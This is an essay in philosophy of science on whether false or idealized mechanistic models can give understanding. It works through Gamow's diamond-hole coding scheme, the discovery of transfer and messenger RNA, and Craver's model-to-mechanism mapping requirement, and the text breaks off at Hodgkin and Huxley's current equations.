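# Can a simple mechanistic model give understanding without describing its target correctly?

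## What the question asks

A scientific model is a description, a set of equations or a physical object that researchers study in place of some part of the world, the model's *target system*. Nearly every model is inaccurate in some respect, and the simplest are inaccurate in almost every respect, yet scientists often say that a very simple model made them understand a phenomenon. Philosophers of science disagree about how far to believe them. Some hold that a false account can at most give people an impression of understanding, or show them how the phenomenon might have come about. Others hold that falsehoods are part of the best understanding that science has.

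The disagreement is sharpest over models of mechanisms. A *mechanism* consists of entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from starting to finishing conditions. In a cell, for example, RNA molecules and ribosomes turn loose amino acids into a protein. Someone who models a mechanism can be wrong about which parts it has and about what they do.

### Models and what they explain

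The *explanandum* is the fact to be explained, and the *explanans* is what someone offers to explain it. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, Carl Hempel (1965) gives the example of a lump of butter that melted because someone put it in a hot frying pan. The explanandum is that the butter melted. The explanans is the heat of the pan, together with a law, which the speaker takes for granted, about the temperature at which butter melts. For Hempel, an explanation of this kind is an argument from laws and particular facts to the explanandum, and its premises must be true.

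That last requirement is a problem for toy models. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) identify these models by three features: they are strongly idealized, they include only a few of the causes or other explanatory factors responsible for the phenomenon, and they refer to a phenomenon in the world, whereas some other models refer only to a body of data. Simplicity and idealization are separate scales, so a model can be complex and highly idealized, or simple and fairly accurate. Toy models are both extremely simple and extremely idealized. An expert can hold a whole toy model in mind, which nobody can do with a climate model that only a computer simulation can solve.

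The Earth's path round the Sun shows how such a model works. The target system is the solar system, and the explanandum is that the path is very nearly an ellipse. The modeller imagines a Sun of mass M, one planet and no force except gravity. Newton's laws then give the planet an acceleration of GM/r² towards the Sun, where r is the distance between them and G is the gravitational constant. Solving the equation of motion for a planet that cannot escape gives

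r = p / (1 + e cos θ), with e less than 1,

where θ is the planet's angle from its point of closest approach, e measures how stretched the curve is and p fixes its size. This is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. A student can follow the derivation in an afternoon, although no solar system like that exists: it has no Moon and no Jupiter.

### Three ways of getting the target wrong

A model can be called "false" for at least three reasons. *Abstraction* is leaving out a feature of the target, as when someone computes a planet's orbit while ignoring the other planets. *Idealization* is deliberately assuming something false to simplify the model, as when a physicist treats gas particles as having no size. A *wrong mechanism* is a mistaken account of what produces the phenomenon. For example, the physicist George Gamow proposed in 1954 that proteins form directly on DNA as their components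 fit into holes in the double helix, an idea that has since been refuted.

Reutlinger and colleagues use "idealization" for both omission (Aristotelian) and distortion (Galilean), because they hold that a modeller who does either asserts something literally false of the target. For omission this seems too strong. A physicist who models a pendulum without mentioning its colour has said nothing false about the colour. The orbit is a harder case, because the calculation in effect sets Jupiter's pull to zero, which is false if meant as a claim about the solar system. So the line between abstraction (omission) and idealization (distortion) is blurred, and most toy models involve both. The distinction is still worth making, because leaving something out needs a different justification from saying something false.

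It is easier to distinguish both of these from a wrong mechanism. An astronomer can put Jupiter back into the calculation and keep the ellipse as a first approximation. A physicist can give the particles a size and correct the result. Nobody can repair Gamow's holes by adding detail, so biologists had to give them up and find something else that puts amino acids in order. The astronomer also knew about Jupiter all along, while Gamow proposed his holes as a mechanism that might be real.

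A defence of one failing therefore doesn't automatically cover the others. Someone who leaves Jupiter out of a model of the Earth's orbit can reply that Jupiter, even at its nearest, pulls on the Earth with less than a ten-thousandth of the Sun's force. Someone who treats molecules as points can reply that molecules in a thin gas fill very little of the container. Neither reply helps defend the holes in DNA that Gamow proposed, because they were the part of his account that explained the order of the amino acids. Examples from gases and orbits are not enough to show that a refuted mechanism can give understanding.

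### Understanding, knowing and the feeling of understanding

A person can look out of the window and know that it is raining without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Stephen Grimm, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), uses this case to separate knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces, from understanding, which seems to need a grasp of how things connect. Even knowing the cause may not be enough for understanding. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, someone learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides. In one sense, she now knows why the tides rise and fall, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the Moon's gravity causes them.

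Many philosophers describe what she lacks as an ability. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa thinks these abilities are nothing special and that ordinary scientific knowledge of explanations already involves them. On his view, understanding still differs from knowing an isolated fact, and this section needs only that distinction.

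Pritchard and Alison Hills also think that someone can understand why something happened without knowing why. Suppose that faulty wiring burned down a man's house, and he happens to consult the only source that explains the fire correctly. Every other source he might have consulted gives a plausible but mistaken explanation. Pritchard and Hills think he understands why the house burned down but doesn't know why, because he found the right explanation by luck. Other philosophers hold that understanding is no more compatible with luck than knowledge is. The man's explanation is true, so the dispute is about how he got it, and doesn't settle whether a false explanation could have given him understanding.

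Feeling that one understands something is different from understanding it. Hempel illustrates this with an old "explanation" of telepathy, which says that human minds are separate on the surface but share a common subconscious, like mountainous islands joined by a continent under the sea. This may well give a listener a sense of understanding, but it is an untestable metaphor, and nobody can work out from it when one mind should pick up another's thoughts. Henk de Regt, a philosopher whose work shaped the recent debate, holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding.

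*Intelligibility* is more than that feeling, and it may be less than understanding. An account is intelligible if it lets a person see how its parts would produce the phenomenon, whether or not they actually do. Unlike a feeling, intelligibility can be tested. De Regt and Dennis Dieks, whose definition Reutlinger and colleagues discuss, call a theory intelligible to scientists who can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, a test that even a false theory can pass. A physicist who finds the kinetic theory of gases intelligible can say at once that heating a gas in a closed container will make its molecules move faster on average and raise its temperature. The islands under the sea fail this test.

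### How understanding became a subject of its own

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science left understanding to psychologists. Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), traces this partly to the nineteenth century, when Johann Gustav Droysen and Wilhelm Dilthey assigned understanding to the humanities and explanation to the natural sciences. Hempel gave the most influential version of this attitude. He wrote that talk of a "realm of understanding" concerns the psychological or pragmatic side of explanation, meaning the side that depends on who is asking. He compared explanation with mathematical proof. A beginner may be fully satisfied with an argument that a mathematician rejects, and mathematics needs a concept of proof that does not vary with the reader. He thought science needs the same kind of concept of explanation.

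Friedman (1974) objected that this leaves out what people want from an explanation. Requiring the explanandum to follow from the explanans does not by itself show how an explanation makes the world more intelligible. Understanding can also have a psychological element without being a matter of taste. Knowledge involves belief, which is a state of mind, and few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Suspicion of understanding persisted, and as late as 2002 J. D. Trout argued that the sense of understanding is not a reliable guide to truth. Höhl credits the change to de Regt, who in 2004 distinguished the feeling of understanding from the achievement, so that philosophers could accept Trout's point about the feeling and still study the achievement. Meanwhile, the epistemologists Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig had been arguing that their field had neglected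 understanding as a good in its own right.

If understanding is an achievement, does it require truth? *Factivism*, which some authors call veritism, is the view that a person understands a phenomenon only through an account that is true or approximately true. *Non-factivism* is the view that falsehoods can be part of genuine understanding.

### How it could happen and how it did

Seeing how a thing could happen may be different both from understanding the actual world and from merely feeling that one does. The idea goes back to William Dray (1957), who retells a magazine item about a baseball game in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*. A radio announcer reported that a fielder had caught a ball high up on the fence. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not see how this was possible. The spectators could see that the fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's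 platform at the back of the field.

Dray called this explaining *how-possibly*, as opposed to explaining *why-necessarily*, which means showing that the event had to happen. To explain how-possibly, one only has to remove a reason for thinking that the event could not have happened. Mentioning the ladder does this without any law about fielders or any account of this fielder's motives. Dray granted that a listener can always go on to ask why the catch had to happen, but he considered that a new question and the first answer already complete.

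Hempel replied with the example of a friend who reports that his teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch. Someone who believes that metals do not melt at so low a temperature would ask how this could have happened. It may be enough to answer that some metals do, such as Wood's alloy. A full explanation would establish that this spoon was one of those that practical jokers have made from Wood's alloy. Hempel meant to show that how-possibly questions are pragmatic, since they arise only for people with certain beliefs. But his example also contains two different kinds of answer, because the remark about Wood's alloy gives a possible cause of the melting, while the finding about this spoon identifies the actual cause.

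Present-day authors contrast how-possibly explanations with *how-actually explanations* rather than "why-necessarily" ones. As Reutlinger and colleagues define the terms, a how-actually explanation has an explanans that is true or approximately true, while a *how-possibly explanation* refers to merely possible factors, such as causes that could bring the phenomenon about. Oddly, these definitions make Dray's own ladder example a how-actually explanation, because the fielder really did climb the ladder. Calling an account a how-possibly explanation in this newer sense doesn't imply that it is false. A person who offers one claims only that something could produce the phenomenon, and may later find that it did.

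### Four questions in one

Suppose the friend accepts the story about Wood's alloy, but the spoon was really made of gallium, another metal with a low melting point. He now has a simple account of what happened that names the wrong metal. Asking whether he "understands" the melted spoon combines four questions, and asking whether a simple mechanistic model can give understanding without describing its target correctly combines the same four.

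1. Can a false model make a phenomenon intelligible? The friend can certainly see how a spoon of Wood's alloy would come to melt in hot punch.
2. Can a false model show how the phenomenon could arise? Here the facts about the world begin to count. Wood's alloy must really melt at the temperature of punch, even if no Wood's alloy was at the party.
3. Can a false model give understanding of the actual target? The friend is wrong about the metal and right that a low melting point was responsible. A factivist will want to know whether that makes his account approximately true, and a non-factivist whether it has to be.
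4. How could one tell? The friend's satisfaction is no help, since he would feel it equally if the spoon had been Wood's alloy. A second spoon from the same set and a cup of lukewarm water would settle the matter, because gallium melts just below 30 °C and Wood's alloy only at about 70 °C.

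## Machamer, Darden and Craver on intelligibility without correctness

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) claimed that a false model can make a phenomenon intelligible, because intelligibility does not depend on correctness. The paper is mainly about what mechanisms are and how neurobiologists and molecular biologists find them. It gives this claim only a few sentences, and they admitted that they were only sketching the argument. The claim rests on their account of mechanisms.

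### Parts, activities and arrows

For Machamer and colleagues, a mechanism consists of *entities* and *activities*. Entities are things such as molecules, membranes and cells. Activities are what these things do, usually named by verbs such as bind, bend, rotate and diffuse. Machamer and colleagues think that a list of things and their properties, which some philosophers consider enough, leaves out how change comes about. We have to know that aspirin relieves headaches before we can know that it has the capacity to relieve them. The entities and activities also need the right organization. For example, two nerve cells have to lie close together for the chemical that one releases to reach the other.

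The definition also requires regularity, meaning that a mechanism always or mostly works the same way under the same conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives later definitions that drop this requirement to include mechanisms that work irregularly or only once, such as the one that led to the First World War.

The most important requirement for intelligibility is *productive continuity*. If a mechanism is described as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity by which one stage produces the next, and a complete description specifies every activity. "She took an aspirin → her headache stopped" may be true, but it doesn't say what activity the arrow stands for. Machamer and colleagues hold that productive continuity makes the connection between stages intelligible.

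### The sodium channel

Their showpiece is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. The fluid inside a resting nerve cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid outside, and sodium is more concentrated outside. What needs explaining is *depolarization*, the rise in voltage when a signal arrives. Sodium ions are positively charged, so the voltage rises if they get in, and they get in through protein channels in the cell's membrane. The description runs as follows:

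1. At the start the channel is shut. One part of the protein is a corkscrew with evenly spaced positive charges, and another part is a hairpin turn with its own pattern of charges.
2. A rise in voltage spreads along the cell to the channel and repels the positive charges in the corkscrew.
3. The corkscrew rotates, and this opens a pore through the membrane.
4. The protein bends, and its hairpins move into the pore, where their charges make the channel selective for sodium.
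5. Sodium ions diffuse in, helped by the attraction of the negative charge inside. The voltage climbs to a peak of about +50 millivolts.

Every arrow here has a verb. The pore opens because the corkscrew turns, and the corkscrew turns because like charges repel.

A "complete" description need not be exhaustive or correct. This one assumes the right temperature and acidity, and it divides one continuous movement into steps. In 2011 William Catterall's group published the first crystal structure of a voltage-gated sodium channel, from a bacterium, which showed the hairpins already in place inside a closed pore. Step 4 is therefore probably wrong about when the hairpins get there, but that error would not have made the description harder for a reader in 2000 to follow.

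### Where an explanation stops

Why do like charges repel? A neurobiologist can leave that to physicists. Machamer and colleagues call this *bottoming out*: a description of a mechanism ends in entities and activities that a scientist, a research group or a field treats as unproblematic. In molecular biology and neurobiology, the entities at the bottom are large molecules, small molecules and ions. The activities are of four kinds:

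- geometrical and mechanical ones, such as fitting, turning and pushing
- electro-chemical ones, such as attracting and bonding
- energetic ones, such as diffusion
- electro-magnetic ones, such as the conduction of nerve impulses

The points where explanations stop change over time. Galileo explained things by analogy with simple machines such as the lever. Chemists and researchers studying electricity later added activities that nobody in his day could have used.

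Descriptions also differ in how much they contain. A *schema* is an abstract description of a type of mechanism, which a scientist knows how to fill in with particular parts and activities. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema that covers most protein synthesis in most species. A *sketch* has gaps that nobody can yet fill. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that included the energy source and where in the cell it happens. However accurate those parts were, the diagram was a sketch by this standard, because a protein is a chain of amino acids in a definite order and the diagram included nothing that could put them in order.

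### The claim itself

In their seventh section, Machamer and colleagues write that the understanding a mechanistic explanation provides "may be correct or incorrect", and that either way the explanation makes the phenomenon intelligible. Intelligibility comes from what they call an "elucidative relation" between the explanandum (the final state) and the explanans (the starting conditions and the entities and activities at work in between). An account elucidates the final state by showing how entities and activities that the field already accepts would produce it.

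From this they conclude that intelligibility depends on the field and the period, since fields stop their explanations at different levels at different times. They also suspect, but don't argue, that intelligibility has roots in the human body. People see things move and collide, and they feel themselves push, pull and rotate. They also suggest that emotional experience underlies the ideas of attraction and repulsion. On this view, scientists extend such experiences to things nobody can see or feel.

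Machamer, Darden and Craver give two examples of explanations that are intelligible but wrong. One is that nerves conduct signals by vibrating internally. Anyone who has plucked a string can see how a disturbance at one end might reach the other. They don't say whose idea this was, but Isaac Newton suggested in the queries to his *Opticks* that vibrations of a subtle medium travel along the nerves, and in 1749 David Hartley based a theory of the mind on the vibration of tiny particles in the nerves and brain. The other example, the holes in DNA proposed by George Gamow, is much better documented, so we can check what the holes explained and where they failed.

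### Counting Gamow's holes

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick described DNA as two intertwined strands, joined by pairs of bases. The four bases are A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T, and C with G. Gamow asked how a sequence of four kinds of base could determine a sequence of about twenty kinds of amino acid. Roth explains in *Deciphering the Genetic Code* that Gamow noticed that neighbouring bases in DNA and neighbouring amino acids in a protein are almost the same distance apart, roughly 0.34 and 0.37 nanometres. So he proposed that proteins form directly on the DNA, with one amino acid for each step along the helix.

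Each amino acid would sit in a diamond-shaped hole with a base at each corner. The left and right corners are a pair, so choosing one settles the other. The top and bottom corners belong to the neighbouring steps and can be any of the four bases. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 diamonds. Gamow then assumed that an amino acid would fit equally well if the top and bottom bases changed places, or if the left and right bases did. The number of different holes follows:

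- The two end bases form an unordered pair. There are 4 pairs of identical bases and 6 pairs of different ones, which makes 10.
- The middle pair is either A with T or C with G, which makes 2.
- 10 × 2 = 20.

The total of 64 is also right. The 8 kinds of hole with identical ends cover 2 diamonds each, and the 12 kinds with different ends cover 4 each, which gives 16 + 48 = 64.

The biologist Sydney Brenner recalled in an interview, *Overlapping triplet code*, that "one thought the magic number had been reached". But Gamow's scheme gives 20 kinds of hole only under both of his assumptions about symmetry. If only the left and right bases can change places, there are 32 kinds, and if only the top and bottom bases can, there are 40. The match with nature was also weaker than it seemed. According to Roth, Gamow started from a list of the 25 most common amino acids and kept the first 20 because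 his scheme had no room for more. Watson and Crick thought his list was poor and wrote their own, which also had 20 entries and turned out to be right.

A second false theory gave the same number. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed that cells read bases three at a time, and that only some triplets have a meaning, chosen so that a cell can never start reading in the wrong place. AAA and the three other triplets of identical bases cannot have a meaning, because in a run of A's nothing would mark where a triplet begins. The remaining 60 triplets fall into 20 groups of three, such as AGU, GUA and UAG (RNA has U in place of T), and only one triplet in each group can have a meaning, which leaves at most 20. Since two incompatible mechanisms led to the fact that needed explaining and both were wrong, deriving that fact from an account is weak evidence for the account, especially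 if its inventor knew the number in advance.

### Why biologists gave up the holes

Watson knew that DNA is in the nucleus but that cells make proteins mostly outside it, so he placed the holes in RNA instead, a related molecule that is plentiful wherever cells make proteins. The bases around each hole would give it a shape that fit one kind of amino acid, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond into a chain. Machamer and colleagues call this version plausible for its time. Its entities and activities could produce the result, and it agreed with the evidence that RNA was involved.

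They say that evidence about ribosomes then refuted it. Ribosomes are the particles on which cells assemble proteins, and they contain most of a cell's RNA. DNA varied a great deal between species, but ribosomal RNA varied so little that its holes could hardly differ enough to produce such different proteins. Machamer and colleagues write that the base *sequences* of ribosomal RNA were similar, but the title of the 1958 study they cite refers to *compositions*, the proportions of the four bases. Nobody could sequence an RNA of that size in 1958.

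This evidence counts against ribosomal RNA as the template. They use it against the idea of holes, but the holes might have been in some other RNA. The problem with the holes was chemical, and it had appeared earlier. In *The involvement of RNA in the synthesis of proteins*, Watson (1962) recalls a frustrating autumn in 1954 that he and Orgel spent trying to design RNA structures with suitable cavities. Plausible shapes for the RNA backbone gave no good cavities. Even when they ignored the backbone, they could not find holes that would distinguish valine from isoleucine, amino acids that differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogens.

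Crick (1955), in *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis*, dropped the idea that amino acids touch the template and proposed that each first joins an adaptor molecule, which recognizes the bases. He also gave a logical argument against Gamow's scheme. In that scheme, each base pair is the middle of one diamond and an end of the diamonds on both sides, so neighbouring amino acids constrain each other. Crick worked out that an amino acid could have the same neighbour on both sides only if that neighbour was one particular amino acid. But biochemists had already found tyrosine between two serines and also between two leucines. Roth adds that changing one base in Gamow's scheme always alters two or three amino acids, whereas sheep insulin differs from another mammal's by only one amino acid.

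Brenner (1957), in *On the Impossibility of All Overlapping Triplet Codes in Information Transfer*, extended the argument to every scheme of this type. Suppose each amino acid depends on three bases and shares two of them with the next. The triplet ACG can then be followed only by the four triplets that begin with CG. So an amino acid that has 17 different successors in real proteins needs at least five triplets, because four triplets allow only 16 successors. Brenner worked by hand through the protein sequences known at the time and added up the minimum number of triplets for each amino acid. The total was 70, but only 64 triplets exist. The 70 is a count of required triplets, not of different runs of three amino acids, as Roth describes it. Seventy such runs would not refute the scheme, since three amino acids in an overlapping scheme span five bases, and five bases allow 1,024 arrangements.

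### The mechanism that replaced them

The adaptors turned out to exist. In 1956 Mahlon Hoagland found that amino acids attach to small RNA molecules, now called transfer RNAs, before joining a protein. Further experiments showed that each transfer RNA carries only one kind of amino acid. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, considers this success exceptional because most hypotheses about how complex biological systems work have been wrong.

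Finding the template took longer. Watson's group had assumed it was ribosomal RNA, which lasts for generations in growing bacteria. But when experimenters introduced a new gene into a bacterium, the cell made the corresponding enzyme at full speed within minutes, and when they destroyed the gene, production stopped within minutes. So the template had to be short-lived. In June 1960 Brenner and François Jacob went to Matthew Meselson's laboratory in Pasadena to look for it. They grew bacteria on heavy isotopes, moved them to a light medium and infected them with a virus. The new RNA made from the virus's DNA attached itself to old, heavy ribosomes, and the new protein appeared there too. Evidently a ribosome could make any protein, using instructions carried by a separate *messenger RNA*.

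In the mechanism that biologists now accept, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA, and enzymes attach each amino acid to its own transfer RNA. On the ribosome, three bases of the transfer RNA form hydrogen bonds with three bases of the messenger. The amino acid joins the growing chain, the messenger moves along by three bases, and the next transfer RNA comes in. Successive triplets don't overlap. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA containing only U to an extract of bacteria, and the extract produced a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. This result refuted the scheme of Crick, Griffith and Orgel, in which UUU codes for no amino acid.

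Physical fit does play a part in the real mechanism. The enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNAs distinguish valine from isoleucine partly by how each fits in a pocket. But the pocket is made of protein and is not involved in reading the sequence of bases.

### Clear, possible or understood

The claim that Gamow's holes made protein synthesis intelligible could mean that the account *felt* clear to people who heard it, that it showed a *possible* way for cells to order amino acids, or that it gave people some *understanding of what cells do*. Machamer and colleagues don't separate these meanings, and their wording is loose enough to suggest all three.

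Machamer, Darden and Craver surely mean that intelligibility is more than a feeling. It depends on an elucidative relation between an account and a final state, and people can be mistaken about whether that relation holds. For example, anyone who repeats Gamow's count can check that there are twenty holes, regardless of how it feels to do so.

The text most strongly supports the claim about possibility. Machamer and colleagues say that descriptions of mechanisms show how things possibly, plausibly or actually work. They say that the explanations that appeal to holes and vibrating nerves each provide intelligibility "by showing how the phenomena might possibly be produced". Both are therefore how-possibly explanations in the modern sense.

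The 2000 paper is poor support for the view that a wrong mechanism gives understanding of its target, although its wording makes it easy to cite for that. Machamer, Darden and Craver say that understanding may be "incorrect" and often call the holes an explanation, which seems to allow that view. But they never say that anyone understood protein synthesis through the holes, and most people call incorrect understanding misunderstanding. Earlier in the paper they say that to describe a phenomenon's mechanism is to explain how it *was* produced, and the holes never produced a protein. Craver himself later required explanations to match the real mechanism.

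An account can be intelligible without even showing that its mechanism could exist. In *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*, Stegmann (2015) examines more than a dozen schemes that researchers in the 1950s called codes, and he treats them all as how-possibly explanations that turned out to be false. He also points out that Gamow left open exactly how an amino acid would interact with a hole to fit it. By the standard of productive continuity, Gamow's scheme lacks an activity at the step that was meant to select the amino acid. Watson and Orgel tried to fill this gap for RNA and failed. If no RNA could have had suitable holes, then Watson's version described a mechanism that molecular biologists in 1954 had not yet ruled out, but it didn't show how cells could possibly make proteins.

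### What makes a relation elucidative?

One obvious complaint is that Machamer and colleagues never define the elucidative relation. They say it is neither correctness nor mere regularity, because for them activities explain and regularities only result from activities. They add that the explanans shows how activities produce the final state, but "showing how" is close to "making intelligible", so this account may be circular. Critics have made a similar complaint about activities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Stathis Psillos argued that the notion is empty because nobody has said what an activity is or how to tell activities from mere correlations.

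Defenders such as Jim Bogen reply that no general definition is needed. They say the word "cause" is abstract and gets its content from particular verbs such as *scrape*, *push* and *carry*, and that it is up to scientists to discover which activities there are. This is a fair answer about activities, since biologists could study hydrogen bonds without a philosophical theory of bonding.

This reply works less well for elucidation. Someone can know what fitting is without knowing whether Gamow's account, which leaves the fit unexplained, elucidates the order of amino acids fully, partly or not at all. A better reply, drawn from the paper's own materials, is that an account elucidates a final state to the extent that every arrow has an activity, the field accepts every activity, and a competent person can work out the final state from the starting conditions. The last condition is close to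 De Regt's test of whether scientists can recognize a theory's consequences without exact calculation. On this reading, elucidation comes in degrees and doesn't require truth. Gamow's scheme does well on deriving the number twenty and badly on how the amino acid is selected. Machamer and colleagues didn't put it this way, but nothing in their paper rules it out.

### Can a field make anything intelligible?

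If intelligibility depends on what a field accepts, an absurd account can be intelligible in a field with absurd standards. For example, physicians who took the four humours as basic could explain a fever by an excess of yellow bile without leaving a gap in the account.

Machamer and colleagues can accept this result. They can call the humoral account intelligible to those physicians without recommending it, and historians need some way of saying that it made sense to competent people. They can also point out that fields don't choose their basic activities at will, because scientists who propose a new activity have to give criteria for recognizing it and show how it works with others. Watson's lecture gives an example of a field that had standards and reasons for them. Before 1953 the physicist Pascual Jordan had suggested that genes might copy themselves through undiscovered long-range forces.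 The chemist Linus Pauling insisted on known short-range forces between surfaces that fit together, and the structure of DNA strengthened Watson and Crick's belief that Pauling was right.

But the holes met those standards. They were surfaces that fit together, as Pauling had recommended, and they were wrong. Researchers in a well-run field can exclude mysterious forces and still find a false mechanism intelligible. If intelligibility has bodily roots, they may make this worse, because people can picture an object dropping into a hole of the right shape far more easily than a hydrogen bond, and in this case the easier picture was wrong. So field-relative standards are harmless for judging intelligibility alone, but they can't replace evidence about whether a mechanism could exist, let alone whether it does.

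### Woodward's counterfactual account

James Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) gives a different account of mechanisms. Woodward agrees that a mechanism has organized parts, but he describes what the parts do by *interventions* instead of activities. An intervention changes one thing from outside and affects other things only through that change. Woodward requires a model of a mechanism to describe each part by a generalization that continues to hold under some range of interventions. It must also be possible to change how one part behaves without changing how the others do. Finally, the model must let people see how the overall result would change if someone altered the parts or their inputs.

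For the sodium channel, this means that a good description includes the claim that a given rise in voltage would push less on the corkscrew if it carried fewer positive charges. Machamer and colleagues also think that descriptions of mechanisms support such claims, but they disagree with Woodward about the basis for these claims. They think that the activity explains, and that the claim about what would happen follows from it. Woodward thinks that verbs alone don't show which activities are relevant. Pushing blood and making a thumping noise are both activities of a beating heart, but muffling the noise wouldn't change the body's oxygen supply, whereas stopping the flow of blood would cut it off.

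His account also suggests a sharper way to separate intelligibility from correctness. A person can use a model to answer questions of the form "what if this were different?", and those answers can agree with the model without agreeing with the world. Gamow's scheme answers many such questions, and three of its answers can be compared with what happens in cells:

| Change to the DNA | Gamow's scheme | Real cells |
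|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the bases in a gene | The order of amino acids changes | The order of amino acids usually changes |
| Replace one base pair | Two or three neighbouring amino acids change | Usually one amino acid changes, or none |
| Delete one base pair | The chain loses one amino acid and its neighbours change | Every triplet after the deletion shifts, and the rest of the protein is usually garbled |

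The scheme is right that the order of the bases controls the order of the amino acids, and this dependence was a real discovery. It is wrong about how the control works, and that error would be most harmful in the case of the deletion. A biologist who relied on the holes to predict the effect would expect a small local flaw in the protein, but in a real cell, a deletion near the start of a gene usually leaves no working protein.

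## Later mechanists who require a match with the real mechanism

Craver later set a stricter standard for explanation than he and his co-authors had in 2000. In *When Mechanistic Models Explain*, Craver (2006) holds that a model explains a phenomenon only if the parts in the model correspond to parts of the mechanism that produces it. He kept this standard in *Explaining the Brain* (2007).

### What a model has to get right

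Craver starts with models that predict well but don't explain. Ptolemy's system of circles gives the positions of the planets in the night sky, but nobody now thinks the circles explain why the planets move. A slide rule can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver calls a model *phenomenal* if it only reproduces the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. How-possibly models go further, and Craver finds them useful for surveying the possibilities, but he doesn't accept them as adequate explanations. To explain adequately, a model has to describe the real parts, what they do and how they fit together.

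Craver realizes that someone could simply insist that Ptolemy's model does explain the planets' motions, so he argues that knowing the real mechanism is more useful. A person who knows the mechanism behind a regularity can tell when the regularity will break down, and can therefore answer more of Woodward's "what if" questions. As indirect evidence, Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, who had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was harmlessly on top, those three kept choosing the far end. They had apparently learned where to insert the stick without understanding what the trap did.

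The chimpanzee experiment is weaker evidence than Craver needs, because the chimpanzees had no account of the trap at all, so it doesn't compare a correct mechanism with a false one. A false mechanism can give right answers about some interventions, as Gamow's scheme did about rearranging the bases of a gene.

Craver has a better argument, which is that two mechanisms can behave alike in normal conditions and differently in unusual ones. A model of the nerve impulse should therefore also cover what happens when a poison blocks the sodium channels or the fibre is wider than usual, as well as any side effects that are of no use to the cell. Craver also gives signs that a part is real, for instance that several independent techniques detect it and that experimenters can use it to change other things. Researchers can use tests like these to find out that a proposed mechanism is false even if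 all its predictions have so far succeeded.

### Did Craver change his mind?

In 2000 Craver and his co-authors called Gamow's holes an explanation, though a wrong one. By the standard of Craver's 2006 paper, the holes are a failed how-possibly model, so the two papers conflict over the word "explanation".

The 2000 paper and the later one need not conflict over intelligibility. In the later paper, Craver doesn't deny that a how-possibly model can be intelligible, and he credits the 2000 paper with the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually descriptions. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) cites both the 2000 paper and Craver's later work for the view that a mechanistic model should be largely true. Most plausibly, Craver came to reserve "explanation" for intelligible accounts that also describe the real mechanism.

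He became more definite about understanding in 2006, when he wrote that the ability to control a system is a mark of understanding how it works, which implies that a person whose model suggests the wrong interventions understands the system less well. He also warns that *filler terms*, words such as "encode", "inhibit" and "process" that name an activity without specifying it, can create an "illusion of understanding". People who forget that "encode" stands for some unknown process will think they have an explanation when they don't. "Fit" was a filler term in Gamow's scheme. He doesn't mean that every false account creates this illusion, and a diagram of boxes and arrows can create it without containing anything false.

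### The mapping requirement

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned this standard into a rule for models, including mathematical ones, which they called the *model-to-mechanism mapping requirement*. A successful explanatory model in cognitive and systems neuroscience has to meet two conditions:

- The variables in the model correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon.
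- The dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

The second condition is there because an equation doesn't distinguish causes from effects. The length of a pendulum determines how long each swing takes. The same formula can be rearranged to calculate the length from the time, even though slowing a pendulum down doesn't make it longer.

Every variable in the model needs a counterpart in the mechanism, but the model can leave out parts of the mechanism, so the requirement allows abstraction. Craver had already written in 2006 that a complete description of a mechanism would be too unwieldy for prediction and "utterly unilluminating to human beings". Modellers can drop details that are irrelevant under the conditions they care about. Different people may ask different questions, but Craver thinks it is an objective matter which details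 are relevant to a given question. For example, sodium channels are relevant to the shape of a nerve impulse, but the cell's DNA is not.

A model with the wrong mechanism fails the requirement, because its central variable corresponds to nothing in the real mechanism. Idealized models are harder to judge. A model that treats a planet as having no size describes it falsely, but the modeled planet still corresponds to a real one. Requiring correspondence doesn't settle how much falsehood is acceptable, and neither does Craver's phrase "true (or true enough)".

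### The equations for a nerve impulse

Craver's main example is Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, which won them a Nobel Prize. A nerve impulse, or *action potential*, is a brief jump in the voltage across the membrane of a nerve fibre. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (1952), Hodgkin and Huxley studied it in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to take a wire inside. They used a *voltage clamp*, a circuit that holds the voltage at a chosen level and measures the current needed to keep it there. When they raised the voltage, the membrane soon let sodium through, then stopped. It was slower to let potassium through, but kept doing so for as long as the voltage stayed up. In a fibre without the clamp, sodium flows in and drives the voltage up, and potassium then flows out and brings it down.

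Hodgkin and Huxley described the two currents as follows:

I_K = G_K n⁴ (V − V_K)

I_Na = G_Na m³h (V − V_Na)

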